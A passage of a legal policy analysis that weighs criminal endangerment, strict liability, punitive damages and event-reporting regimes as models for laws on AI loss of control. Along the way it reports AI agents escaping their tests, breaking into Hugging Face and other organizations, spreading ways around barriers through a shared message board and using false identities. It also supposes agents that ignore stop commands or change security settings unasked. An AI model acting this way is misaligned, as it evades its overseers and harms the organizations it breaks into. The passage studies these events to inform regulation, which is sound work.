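After the attack, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law but that more work remained. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident because it gave the state "multiple" ways to act, but he did not say which would have applied. SB 1047 would at least have required annual outside audits. An audit might have found the message board in May or June, but yearly visits could easily have missed it.

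OpenAI's request for an amendment is consistent with the office's position that the law did not apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside the existing disclosure and enforcement rules. In response to criticism, Governor Newsom's spokesperson said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

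The statement about enforcement may be too broad. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, and SB 53 lets him seek penalties if a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework. He could examine whether OpenAI followed its framework after the alerts in June and July, even if the company never had to report the attack.

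## Endangerment crimes and strict liability for escaping hazards

SB 53 did not clearly require a report of any of the 2026 incidents, largely because nobody was injured. Some much older laws on dangerous things can apply even without an injury. A person commits an endangerment offense by creating a danger, even if nobody is hurt. Strict liability makes a person pay for harm without proof of fault, and English judges developed one branch of it for hazards that escape. Both look like precedents for a law on loss of control, but they support very different rules.

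### Crimes of creating a danger

The Model Penal Code is a draft criminal code published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It has no force until a legislature adopts it, but many states have copied parts of it. Under section 211.2, a person commits a misdemeanor by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury".

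Endangering one person is enough for an endangerment crime. The risked injury must be serious, such as permanent disfigurement or lasting loss of the use of a limb, but it doesn't have to happen. California's reporting rule for loss of control, by contrast, requires an actual injury, which can be minor.

Section 211.2 requires recklessness. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who never noticed the risk is at most negligent, and so does not commit the offense.

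Section 220.2 covers catastrophes caused by explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, the collapse of a building, the release of poison gas or radioactive material, or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Causing a catastrophe is a felony if the person acts purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessly creating a risk of one is a misdemeanor.

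The section also makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly or recklessly fail to take reasonable measures against a catastrophe. The offense applies to people who have a legal duty to act, and to people who did or agreed to the act "causing or threatening" the catastrophe. Suppose an engineer starts a test, learns that the agent has entered a water utility's control system, and goes home without stopping it. The word "threatening" suggests that the engineer could be guilty even if a colleague stopped the agent in time.

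The Code's arson section includes a duty to raise the alarm. A person who knows that a fire is endangering lives, and neither tries to control it nor promptly raises the alarm, commits a misdemeanor if he started the fire, even lawfully, or if it is on property he controls. A developer whose authorized test has escaped is in much the same position. The drafters rejected a general duty to report dangerous fires because they thought it inappropriate for criminal law.

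### How Pennsylvania's courts have read the offense

Pennsylvania adopted section 220.2 with few changes, although the Pennsylvania Statutes make risking a catastrophe a third-degree felony instead of a misdemeanor. The Pennsylvania General Assembly also copied the endangerment offense almost word for word in *Recklessly endangering another person*.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Hughes* (1976) concerned a worker at a Philadelphia ink factory who spilled about half a gallon of flammable solvent and then dropped a match while lighting a cigarette. Two firefighters died in the fire that followed. The court rejected the worker's argument that "risk" and "catastrophe" were too vague for a criminal statute. It read "catastrophe" as widespread injury or damage and held that the recklessness requirement made the prohibited risk specific enough.

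Nine years later, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided a harder case, *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985). A garage owner and his two sons had taken money to pour hundreds of thousands of gallons of industrial waste down a borehole into an abandoned mine. In July 1979 the waste escaped into the Susquehanna River and left an oil sheen from bank to bank for 35 miles. State officials contained most of it. A lower court threw out the convictions for risking a catastrophe because the evidence was too weak, but the Supreme Court restored them by a vote of four to three.

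The majority considered it "of no moment" that officials had averted a disaster, because the crime was exposing the public to the risk of one. The prosecution did not need experts to testify exactly how toxic the waste was. The majority compared the case to a driver who speeds a full school bus through a red light and luckily hits nothing.

The dissenting judges accepted that a person can be guilty without causing a disaster, but they wanted proof that the act could have caused one. The prosecution had not shown that the waste killed any fish, or that the traces in Danville's drinking water were harmful. The judges wrote that tossing a match onto a bare marble floor does not risk a catastrophe merely because fire is dangerous.

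The dissent's approach would suit AI better. Jurors know what a speeding bus can do, but they have no such experience of an escaped AI agent. Its danger depends on its abilities and on what it can reach, so a prosecutor would need expert evidence of both. The prosecutor would have to show the jury something like the earlier estimate of the chance of mass harm after an escape, and prove the risk beyond a reasonable doubt.

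*Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005), from the same court, makes it easier to apply the offense to new kinds of danger. The owners of a nightclub on a Philadelphia pier had ignored engineers' warnings for years. On the morning of May 18, 2000, an engineer told them that the pier would probably collapse between 8 and 9 that night. They opened anyway, and the pier fell at about 8, killing three women and injuring 43 others. The court held that the dangerous "means" can be anything with the potential to cause a catastrophe, even if it is not in the statute's list or dangerous in itself.

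On that reading, a Pennsylvania prosecutor might be able to charge the reckless use of an AI agent under existing law. But the statute punishes a risk created "in the employment of" dangerous means, and the court accepted that knowingly ignoring an inevitable collapse might not be enough by itself. The case could go to trial because the owners had promoted the club, let the public in and covered up the cracks.

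A developer that ignores a report about its agents' behavior might therefore escape this charge, though perhaps not a charge of failing to prevent a catastrophe. A developer that restarts the agents and assures customers that they are contained would have a much weaker defense.

### Other states' lists and counts

Some states set minimum numbers of people hurt or buildings damaged. Missouri defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to ten or more people, substantial damage to five or more buildings, or serious damage to a vital public facility, according to Combs's *RSMo §574.080* (2024). Its offense is knowingly *causing* a catastrophe, so the minimums apply to harm that has occurred. New Jersey also sets minimums, but its offense, which the New Jersey Code (2009) titles "causing or risking widespread injury or damage", covers risks as well, so they can also apply to forecast harm.

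Missouri's list also includes bacteria, viruses and any other "dangerous and difficult to confine force or substance". Maine's statute uses similar words and also lists viruses. A virus is the closest thing in these statutes to a program that copies itself, because both can multiply beyond what anyone released. Software is probably not a "force or substance", but it could fall under Pennsylvania's "any other means".

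### Why the offense needs a blameworthy person

Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code can do without a casualty count partly because it excludes trivial cases by requiring recklessness, the conscious disregard of a risk. This requirement rules out accidents that nobody could have expected, however close they came to disaster. If a legislature borrowed the offense for AI without requiring recklessness, the offense would lose much of what keeps it narrow.

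A model cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person was. This would be difficult in a large company, where knowledge is scattered. One engineer may know that an agent has left its test environment, another may know that it can operate industrial equipment, and the manager who approves the next run may know neither. According to OpenAI's account of July 2026, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the agents' message board meant. If a jury believed this, it would be a defense to a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors would first face another problem under section 211.2, because no published account suggests that the attack on Hugging Face put anyone in danger of death or serious injury.

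Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticizes offenses of this kind for mixing the question of which risks the law forbids with the question of whether a particular defendant deserves punishment. People need to know the answer to the first before they act, while a court decides the second afterward. The Code covers the second question in detail through its definition of recklessness but largely leaves out the first.

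Suppose two companies run the same risky test, but only the first company's staff have read about an earlier escape in a similar test. A court could find only those staff reckless, because recklessness depends on what the defendant knew. A third company that read both verdicts still wouldn't know whether it may run the test.

Robinson accepts that no law can describe every forbidden risk, but he says the law could at least tell people to weigh the probability of harm, its severity and the benefit of the activity. His example is dynamite, whose risks may be acceptable for building a hospital but not for entertaining an explosives club. Likewise, a hacking test that helps defenders find flaws can justify more risk than one a company runs for publicity.

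A legislature writing an AI offense could also state the forbidden conduct directly. For instance, it could prohibit reconnecting an agent to the internet after it has broken out of a test until an outside reviewer has approved the repairs. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the person knew about the breakout and reconnected the agent before that approval. The offense would still require a blameworthy choice, but a jury would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

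Robinson also objects that the Code grades these offenses the same regardless of whether the defendant actually created any danger. The Code presumes recklessness and danger whenever somebody knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he believed it was loaded. Under this approach, an engineer who releases an agent into what he believes is a live hospital network might be guilty even if a colleague had replaced the network with a simulation. Robinson argues that most state legislatures would want a lighter sentence when there was no real danger, because they think results matter.

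### Rylands v Fletcher and the rule on escapes

Strict liability for escapes began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir above some disused mine shafts. The water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. In the court below, Mr Justice Blackburn had stated the rule that people who bring onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their peril. Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, added that the rule applies only when the use of the land is "non-natural".

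The House of Lords later narrowed the rule in *Read v Lyons* (1947), where a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured a government inspector there. She did not allege negligence. The judges held that she could not recover under *Rylands* because nothing had escaped from premises that the defendant occupied or controlled. Someone injured in the street by the same explosion could at least have shown an escape.

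In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled by a tannery over many years seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that defendants are liable only for the kind of damage they could reasonably have foreseen, and nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen the contamination. Defendants are still liable for foreseeable damage even if they took every care to prevent the escape.

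An AI developer in the same position could not avoid liability by proving that its containment was excellent. It could argue that nobody foresaw the kind of harm that followed, but a claimant could use the developer's published safety framework to show what the developer foresaw.

*Transco v Stockport* (2004) restricted the rule again. A pipe supplying water to a block of council flats leaked and washed away an embankment, leaving a gas main without support. The gas company, Transco, spent about £94,000 to make the main safe and sued the council. The House of Lords kept the *Rylands* rule but refused the claim, because supplying water to flats is neither exceptionally dangerous nor unusual. Lord Bingham also treated the rule as protecting rights in land, so it gives no compensation for death or personal injury.

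### The American rules on dangerous activities and wild animals

American courts mostly took a different approach to strict liability, based on how dangerous the activity is. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* summarizes judge-made law, and courts often follow it but need not. It treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if the activity is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. A person who carries on such an activity must pay for the physical harm that results from the risk, even if nothing escapes from anyone's land. In the United States, the inspector in *Read v Lyons* would not have lost her case merely because she was inside the factory.

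Under a separate rule for animals, the owner of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. A dog's owner is normally strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the dog is dangerous in a way that is unusual for dogs.

The table compares these rules with the two endangerment offenses.

| Rule | Is fault necessary? | Is an escape necessary? | Is harm necessary? | What follows |
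|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment (section 211.2) | Yes, recklessness | No | No, danger to one person is enough | Criminal conviction |
| Risking a catastrophe (section 220.2) | Yes, recklessness | No | No, but the risk must be of widespread injury or damage | Criminal conviction |
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | No | Yes | Yes, to rights in land | Compensation |
| American rule on abnormally dangerous activities | No | No | Yes, physical harm | Compensation |
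| American rule on wild animals | No | No | Yes, physical harm | Compensation |

Suppose a developer's engineers know that an agent ignores one stop command in 50. To meet a launch date, they connect it to the valves of a town's gas network. The agent ignores a stop command, and a worker closes the valve by hand in time to prevent any injury. The engineers may be guilty of endangerment, but there is no injured person to compensate under strict liability.

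In another case, a careful developer's agent escapes through a flaw that no expert had noticed and wrecks $40 million worth of factory machinery. Nobody committed an endangerment offense because nobody was reckless, but the developer could still have to pay for the damage under strict liability.

If the careful developer's agent had escaped without causing damage, the developer would not be liable under either body of law. A legislature that wants to penalize a harmless loss of control can therefore cite endangerment as a precedent only for cases where somebody is proved to be at fault. It does not need that precedent to require developers to report escapes, because a penalty for failing to report punishes the developer's silence afterward, and the developer can be at fault for that silence even if it was not at fault for the escape.

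### How well the rules fit software

An English court would have trouble finding that an AI agent had escaped. Under *Read v Lyons*, the thing must leave a place that the defendant occupies or controls. A developer that rents its servers may occupy no land at the site, and its agent could break into a neighboring customer's machine without leaving the building. A judge is unlikely to treat the boundary of a network like the boundary of land, because *Transco* ties the rule so closely to land.

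The American rules do not depend on land, but they require physical harm, meaning bodily injury or damage to physical property. Machinery damaged by overheating would qualify, but copied source code and stolen credentials, the main losses at Hugging Face, probably would not. An injured company might have other claims, such as negligence, but it would then have to prove fault.

A model that escapes by copying itself is also harder to detect and contain than an escaped animal. When a tiger escapes, the keeper finds an empty cage, and the danger ends when somebody catches the animal. When a model copies its weights to an outside server, the original keeps running normally, so nothing appears to be missing. A developer who deletes one copy may not know whether others exist. If strict liability covered every later act of every copy, a single escape could produce claims for decades, including for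 harm done by copies that strangers had found and retrained.

English courts generally excuse the owner of a dangerous thing when a stranger's unforeseeable act caused the escape. A developer could raise that defense if an attacker hijacked its AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page. The claimant could answer that developers know about such attacks and should expect them. The defense would be much weaker if the model acted without anyone's instructions, which is what people usually mean by loss of control.

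A related weakness of the rule for wild animals is that it assumes the danger lies in the animal, regardless of who controls it. But a model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions and the software around it, as OpenAI found when it changed both and repeated its hacking test.

The rule for dogs may be a better guide. A developer would not automatically be liable for the first harm its model caused. Once a test or a harmless escape had given it reason to know that the model tends to break out, it would be strictly liable for harm from later breakouts. A drawback is that a developer could protect itself by not testing.

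### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed the fullest argument for applying strict liability to AI. The law holds people liable for harm caused by abnormally dangerous activities even if they took reasonable precautions, and in his Noema article *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. He compares it to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite.

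Whether a court would agree depends partly on how it describes the activity. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so "using AI" is in common use, but only a few companies are "training and testing frontier agents that can hack." The other condition is harder to satisfy, since a developer could argue that reasonable care would remove most of the risk. For example, the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests looks more like a preventable mistake than a risk that remains despite every precaution. Weil's supporters could reply that several of the best-funded companies in the field had escapes within a few months, so reasonable care is evidently not enough.

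A deeper problem with strict liability is that it gives companies too little incentive to prevent the worst disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, Weil writes, the compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance. The company would then have no financial reason to care whether the disaster was ten times worse.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the missing amount earlier through punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the injured person lost. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them when an AI system causes harm that a company can afford to pay for, if that harm is connected with a risk of much larger harm that the company could not afford to pay for.

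In a hypothetical case, a company can pay at most $50 billion, and its new agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The disaster would leave $4.95 trillion unpaid, which comes to $49.5 million when multiplied by its probability. The agent also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, with $20 million in damage. To make the company bear the whole risk, a court would add $4.95 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because a 1-in-100 chance of paying that amount is worth $49.5 million.

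This resembles an event-type rule in that the award depends on what the accident reveals about future danger and very little on the accident's size. But it still requires an accident. Weil uses "near misses" to mean cases of real harm that could have been much worse. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act uses a broader idea of a near miss that includes events that harmed nobody. If the agent in the example escaped and did no damage, nobody could sue, and the company would pay nothing toward the $49.5 million.

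### Objections to relying on liability

Punitive damages on this scale face a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The award in the example is almost 250 times the compensation. The Court does allow judges to consider the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil, but it has mostly considered potential harm to the person who sued, not to millions of others.

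Courts would also have to estimate the chance of the disaster. If the true chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the correct award would fall from $4.95 billion to $495 million. Each party could find qualified experts to defend its figure, and nobody could check either figure against experience.

Another objection is that companies might suppress small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a company could train its agent to avoid the minor thefts that lead to lawsuits but leave its ability to escape unchanged. In the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a forum post about Weil's paper, one participant accepts this danger and proposes basing the award on how much reducing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The award should be high if halving the small accidents would also halve the chance of disaster, and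 small or zero if it would leave that chance unchanged. This refinement is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate a second quantity.

Weil concedes two further limits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. One company's progress may push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and liability is not an appropriate way to charge the first company for the resulting harm. Liability also works badly for a disaster that gives no warning. In the example, if the chance of a smaller accident were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the award would have to be $4.95 trillion, which no company could pay.

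Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly serve as a "gap-filler" until governments set up proper regulation. Weil's reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), defends a larger role for liability because it directly addresses what he sees as the central problem of frontier AI, that companies create risks other people bear. His critics have the stronger case on loss of control, because its early signs are often harmless and harmless events do not create liability. Victims also have to know about the harm before they can sue, and some victims of the 2026 break-ins did not know.

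By February 2026, when Weil was due to speak at Harvard College (2026), his framework also included compulsory liability insurance, with the required amount rising as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. The insurance requirement could apply before anyone is harmed. An insurer covering a possible $50 billion loss would want to know how often a developer's agents had escaped, including when they did no damage, and could charge more or refuse cover if the developer would not disclose this.

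## Event reporting in nuclear power, pathogen research, aviation and cybersecurity

An insurer would have to negotiate for reports of AI escapes that cause no harm. Regulators in nuclear power, pathogen research and aviation already receive reports of events that hurt nobody, and in 2022 Congress ordered a similar rule for cyberattacks. Such rules work best when the people who must report an event can easily tell that it has happened.

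### How the nuclear scale rates an event with no release

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) designed it to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. One death from radiation puts an event at Level 4, and Chernobyl was rated Level 7.

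Most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure that harm nobody. According to the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), if officials rated only actual consequences, all of these events would be at Level 0, and the scale could not separate a serious failure from a trivial one. Officials therefore also rate damage to "defence in depth", the series of safeguards between a fault and a disaster.

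For a running reactor, the rating depends on whether the event required the safeguards to work, how badly they had degraded, and how likely they were to be needed. For most other nuclear facilities, it depends on how bad the accident would be if every safeguard failed, and how many independent layers of protection remained. Raters can add one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, or if the event exposed poor procedures or a poor safety culture. Without actual consequences, the rating cannot exceed Level 3.

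At Sweden's Forsmark 1 reactor on July 25, 2006, for example, a short circuit in a switchyard outside the plant left two emergency diesel generators inoperable, according to NEA's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011). Two others started promptly and kept the reactor safe until staff started the failed pair by hand 22 minutes later (World Nuclear News' *Forsmark investigation* (2007)).

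According to the event report, republished by the Laka Foundation, the reactor had more than enough cooling, so the event merited Level 1. The rating rose to Level 2 because a common cause had disabled two of the four inverters in the backup power supply.

No radioactive material escaped, but the Swedish regulator, SKI, reviewed the event and found that the company had not followed its own management system when making technical changes and running tests. SKI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007) records that it placed Forsmark under special supervision and would not approve trial operation at higher power during that time. A rule that applied only after an injury would have missed this evidence.

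The extra level for a common cause would suit AI agents well. OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, but they shared a message board, so one agent's way around a barrier could spread to hundreds of others.

The IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* also rates missing radioactive material. It places the loss or theft of a highly radioactive sealed source at Level 3 and the theft of a weak one at Level 1. Officials could similarly grade the theft of model weights by what the model can do.

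That would be harder than grading a radioactive source. Engineers can measure how much radioactive material a source or reactor contains, and that amount limits how bad an accident could be. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is its capability test results, which are much less reliable.

INES also does not require anyone to report events. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* describes its use as voluntary and warns against basing emergency decisions on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't require plants to use the scale. Under the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), NRC staff rate the non-medical events that reach the agency's operations center and send those at Level 2 or above to the IAEA. An AI scale could likewise help an agency sort its reports, but a separate rule would have to determine which events developers report.

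A drafter who borrowed INES would also have to widen its scope, because it excludes security-related events and malicious acts, and most of the AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins.

### A physical barrier around a listed pathogen

American laboratories are legally required to report the theft or loss of certain dangerous agents and toxins, even if no one is harmed. The federal rules in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* list 44 of them, including the Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. Under section 73.19, a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify law enforcement and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, even if it has already recovered the material.

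A laboratory must also immediately report a release that exposes a worker or gets "outside of the primary barriers" of the containment area. In either case, a full form is due within seven days.

Suppose a technician in a sealed laboratory drops a vial of Ebola virus and it breaks outside the safety cabinet. Disinfectant kills the virus, and nobody falls ill. The laboratory must still report what hazard the virus posed, how much escaped, for how long, into what environment, and how many people it might have exposed.

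The Department of Health and Human Services judged the risk in advance, when it listed the virus as a potentially severe threat, so the laboratory can tell that the duty applies without estimating the chance of an epidemic. For some toxins, the rules set a minimum quantity, such as 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. These minimums exclude trivial cases, as a casualty count does, but a scientist can check the quantity before anything goes wrong.

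The regulations do not define "primary barriers", but a definition is hardly necessary because biologists already use the term for the equipment closest to the pathogen, such as a safety cabinet. AI developers have no equally settled term for the edge of a test environment, which may include rented servers, a package repository and a partly open internet connection.

Other duties make a loss easier to detect. Laboratories must keep an inventory and record everyone who enters the areas containing the listed agents. Officials can inspect without notice. Staff must receive contact details for government hotlines where they can raise concerns anonymously, so the CDC does not depend entirely on a laboratory's managers to learn of a problem.

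An inventory would not reveal that somebody had copied a model, so a developer needs records of who opened the files and what data left its network.

### Named malfunctions in aviation

Aviation has no single barrier whose failure marks an incident, so its regulators rely on a list. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an incident broadly, as an occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". If operators had to report everything that met this definition, they could dispute what "could" affect safety. Section 830.5 instead requires them to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, of accidents and of the serious incidents on a closed list.

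The list includes fire in flight, a flight control malfunction, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. Several entries have built-in limits:

- A loss of information from more than half of an aircraft's electronic cockpit displays counts, but flickering does not.
- A hydraulic failure on a large aircraft counts if the crew has to keep relying on the only remaining system to move the flight controls.
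- An automatic collision warning during an instrument flight counts if the crew had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision.

Much like INES, the hydraulic entry depends on how many safeguards remain. The collision entry requires more judgment, because somebody must decide whether the risk was substantial. A list can include a few such entries if most of the others require little judgment.

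Harm affects the duty to file a written report more than the duty to notify. An aircraft operator must notify the NTSB immediately of a listed incident, just as it must of a fatal crash. It must also file a written report within 10 days of an accident, meaning an event that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. For a harmless incident, it must file a report only if the NTSB asks. This limits paperwork while keeping investigators informed.

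The operator must preserve flight recorders, wreckage and internal documents until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. In 2010 the board added six types of incident to the list that operators must report immediately, including engine failures in which debris escapes other than through the exhaust. Late notification of engine and component failures had caused it to lose critical evidence, according to Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010). Operators already had to report such failures to the Federal Aviation Administration, but the NTSB wanted immediate notice.

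Some commercial operators must report less dramatic faults separately under eCFR's *Service difficulty reports*, including false fire warnings during flight. A false warning endangers nobody by itself, but a crew that has seen several may be slower to believe a real one.

The NTSB notification rule has no exception for test flights. An operator must report an in-flight fire whether the flight is carrying passengers or testing a new engine. Under several AI laws and bills, by contrast, a developer can argue about whether an incident happened during a test and what the test was for.

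### Why the cyber rule is a harder case

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on March 15, 2022. It covers organizations in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and finance, and leaves the detailed rule to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Organizations would have 72 hours to report a covered incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

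A cyber incident must be an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of its information, as quoted in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The word "actually" excludes attacks that defenders blocked, so the reporting duty is narrower than the aviation rule, which covers some near misses.

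The incident must also be "substantial". Under CISA's proposed rule, as National Law Review summarizes it, an incident qualifies if it involves any of the following:

- a substantial leak, corruption or outage of data or systems
- serious damage to the organization's safety or its ability to recover
- a significant interruption of its work
- a significant breach by way of another company, such as a supplier

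None of these reporting rules requires an injury, but each depends on interpreting an adjective such as "significant". If hackers shut down a hospital's appointment system for three hours, the hospital's lawyers must decide whether the disruption was significant while its engineers are still restoring the system.

The ransom duty is much easier to apply, because a company knows whether and when it paid. A ransom payment is as easy to recognize as an engine fire, whereas deciding whether an attack is reportable calls for legal advice. The duty covers payments even when the attack itself would not be reportable, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

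CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. If one in ten filed one report a year, the agency would receive about 87 reports a day. Commenters warned that the definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents (Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Many asked for a narrower scope and clearer key terms (MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*).

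AI laws cover far fewer companies, but one developer may run thousands of agents at once. A handful of developers could therefore overload the reporting system if the definition of loss of control included every disobeyed instruction.

CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for a final rule, and then aimed for May 2026. A lapse in funding for its parent department delayed public meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA also missed its later target of September, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1.

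The review was still pending on November 11, and the reporting duties were not in force, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). More than four and a half years had passed since Congress acted. The vague definition does not fully explain the delay, because companies also objected to the cost and to overlap with other federal rules.

Once the rule takes effect, CISA will be able to issue subpoenas, and the proposal would make organizations keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). These measures help investigators establish what happened, but they do not help a company tell whether an incident is substantial.

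CIRCIA would be a poor substitute for an AI reporting rule because it requires the victim of an attack to report it. If OpenAI's agents broke into a covered company, that company would have to report the break-in, but OpenAI would not. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had noticed them, so a rule like CIRCIA could not have made either organization report within 72 hours of the attack.

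### What loss-of-control clauses have and lack

AI laws and bills already contain versions of most of the features that make the older rules workable, but no single text has them all.

| Feature | Where AI rules have it | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | The FRONTIER Act covers unauthorized access to weights; the EU Code covers exfiltration | "Loss of control" in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act refers to no boundary |
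| A closed list | California, New York and the FRONTIER Act each list four types of incident | One of the four, loss of control, has no definition |
| An agreed scale | Researchers have proposed several | No law has adopted one or given an agency the job of rating incidents |
| Protection for people who report | California protects some safety staff | The protection depends partly on a forecast of mass harm |
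| An investigator with powers | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | The California office that receives reports has no power to inspect developers |

The closed list is the easiest of these to improve. A legislature could replace "loss of control" with several events that an engineer can recognize, much as the NTSB lists specific events instead of asking operators to report everything that "could affect" safety. One entry might be an agent connecting to a computer outside the network that its developer authorized for a test. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests would both qualify, without anyone having to decide whether the models had evaded control.

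That entry would miss the UK AI Security Institute's case, because the institute had given its agents internet access. A second entry could cover an agent that uses a false identity to deal with someone outside the test. The Medicare breach would need a third entry, for unauthorized access to another organization's system. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act already includes that kind of access.

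Any such list will omit some new kind of behavior, so an agency needs the power to amend it. The NTSB added its six types of incident by regulation, but California's legislature would have to pass another bill to add the event that OpenAI proposed after the Hugging Face attack.

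## The objections that loss-of-control clauses are too broad or too vague

Loss-of-control clauses face two objections. A clause is too broad if it covers events that the legislature had no reason to include, and too vague if people cannot tell what it covers. A law that required a report of every AI error would be too broad even though its meaning was clear. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that makes "loss of control" reportable without defining it, is mainly vague. By contrast, reporting rules for aircraft and pathogens work because the people who must report an event can usually tell that it has happened.

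### Three everyday failures

The breadth objection is strongest against S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. One of its seven limbs covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Three ordinary failures show how far the wording reaches:

- A lawyer asks a chatbot for a 200-word summary and gets 300 words.
- A travel assistant keeps searching for hotels for 40 seconds after its user presses stop, because the user's phone has lost its signal.
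- An office assistant cannot open a folder, so it changes the folder's security settings without asking. It tells the user, who changes them back.

| Failure | Loss-of-control scenario in S. 2938? | "Evading" control under the state laws? | "Loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long summary | Yes | No | No |
| Delayed stop | Probably | No, because the command never arrived | Arguable |
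| Changed settings | Yes | Arguable, but with no prospect of mass harm it is not a catastrophic risk | Arguable, though the user could reverse it at once |

Only the changed settings would interest a security team, yet S. 2938 puts all three failures in the same category. The Department of Energy would also use its findings to propose ways of managing superintelligence, which under the bill's text could include "potential nationalization". The usual defense, that the bill only collects data and so nobody pays a fine for a long summary, is therefore incomplete. Congress should not consider a step like nationalization based on a total made up mostly of trivial errors.

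Published criticism of S. 2938 has focused on the burden it places on companies. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill's text contains no approval step, although Reason describes it as requiring approval before deployment. Ball's point still has some merit, because the bill sets no limit on how long the department can keep requesting material from a developer.

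### When a model refuses its user

Suppose a man tells a chatbot to track his former wife's phone, and it refuses, as its developer trained it to do. Under S. 2938, this is a loss-of-control scenario only if the man is one of the system's "operators", a word the bill does not define. If he is, the refusal counts because it goes against his instruction, but obeying him would also count because it would go against the developer's.

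The state definitions raise a similar question because they cover a model that evades the control of its developer *or* user. "Evading" describes a refusal poorly, since the user can still close the program, and this refusal threatens no mass harm. The FRONTIER Act's reporting clause has no casualty count that would exclude the refusal, but the developer can reasonably answer that it never lost control of the model.

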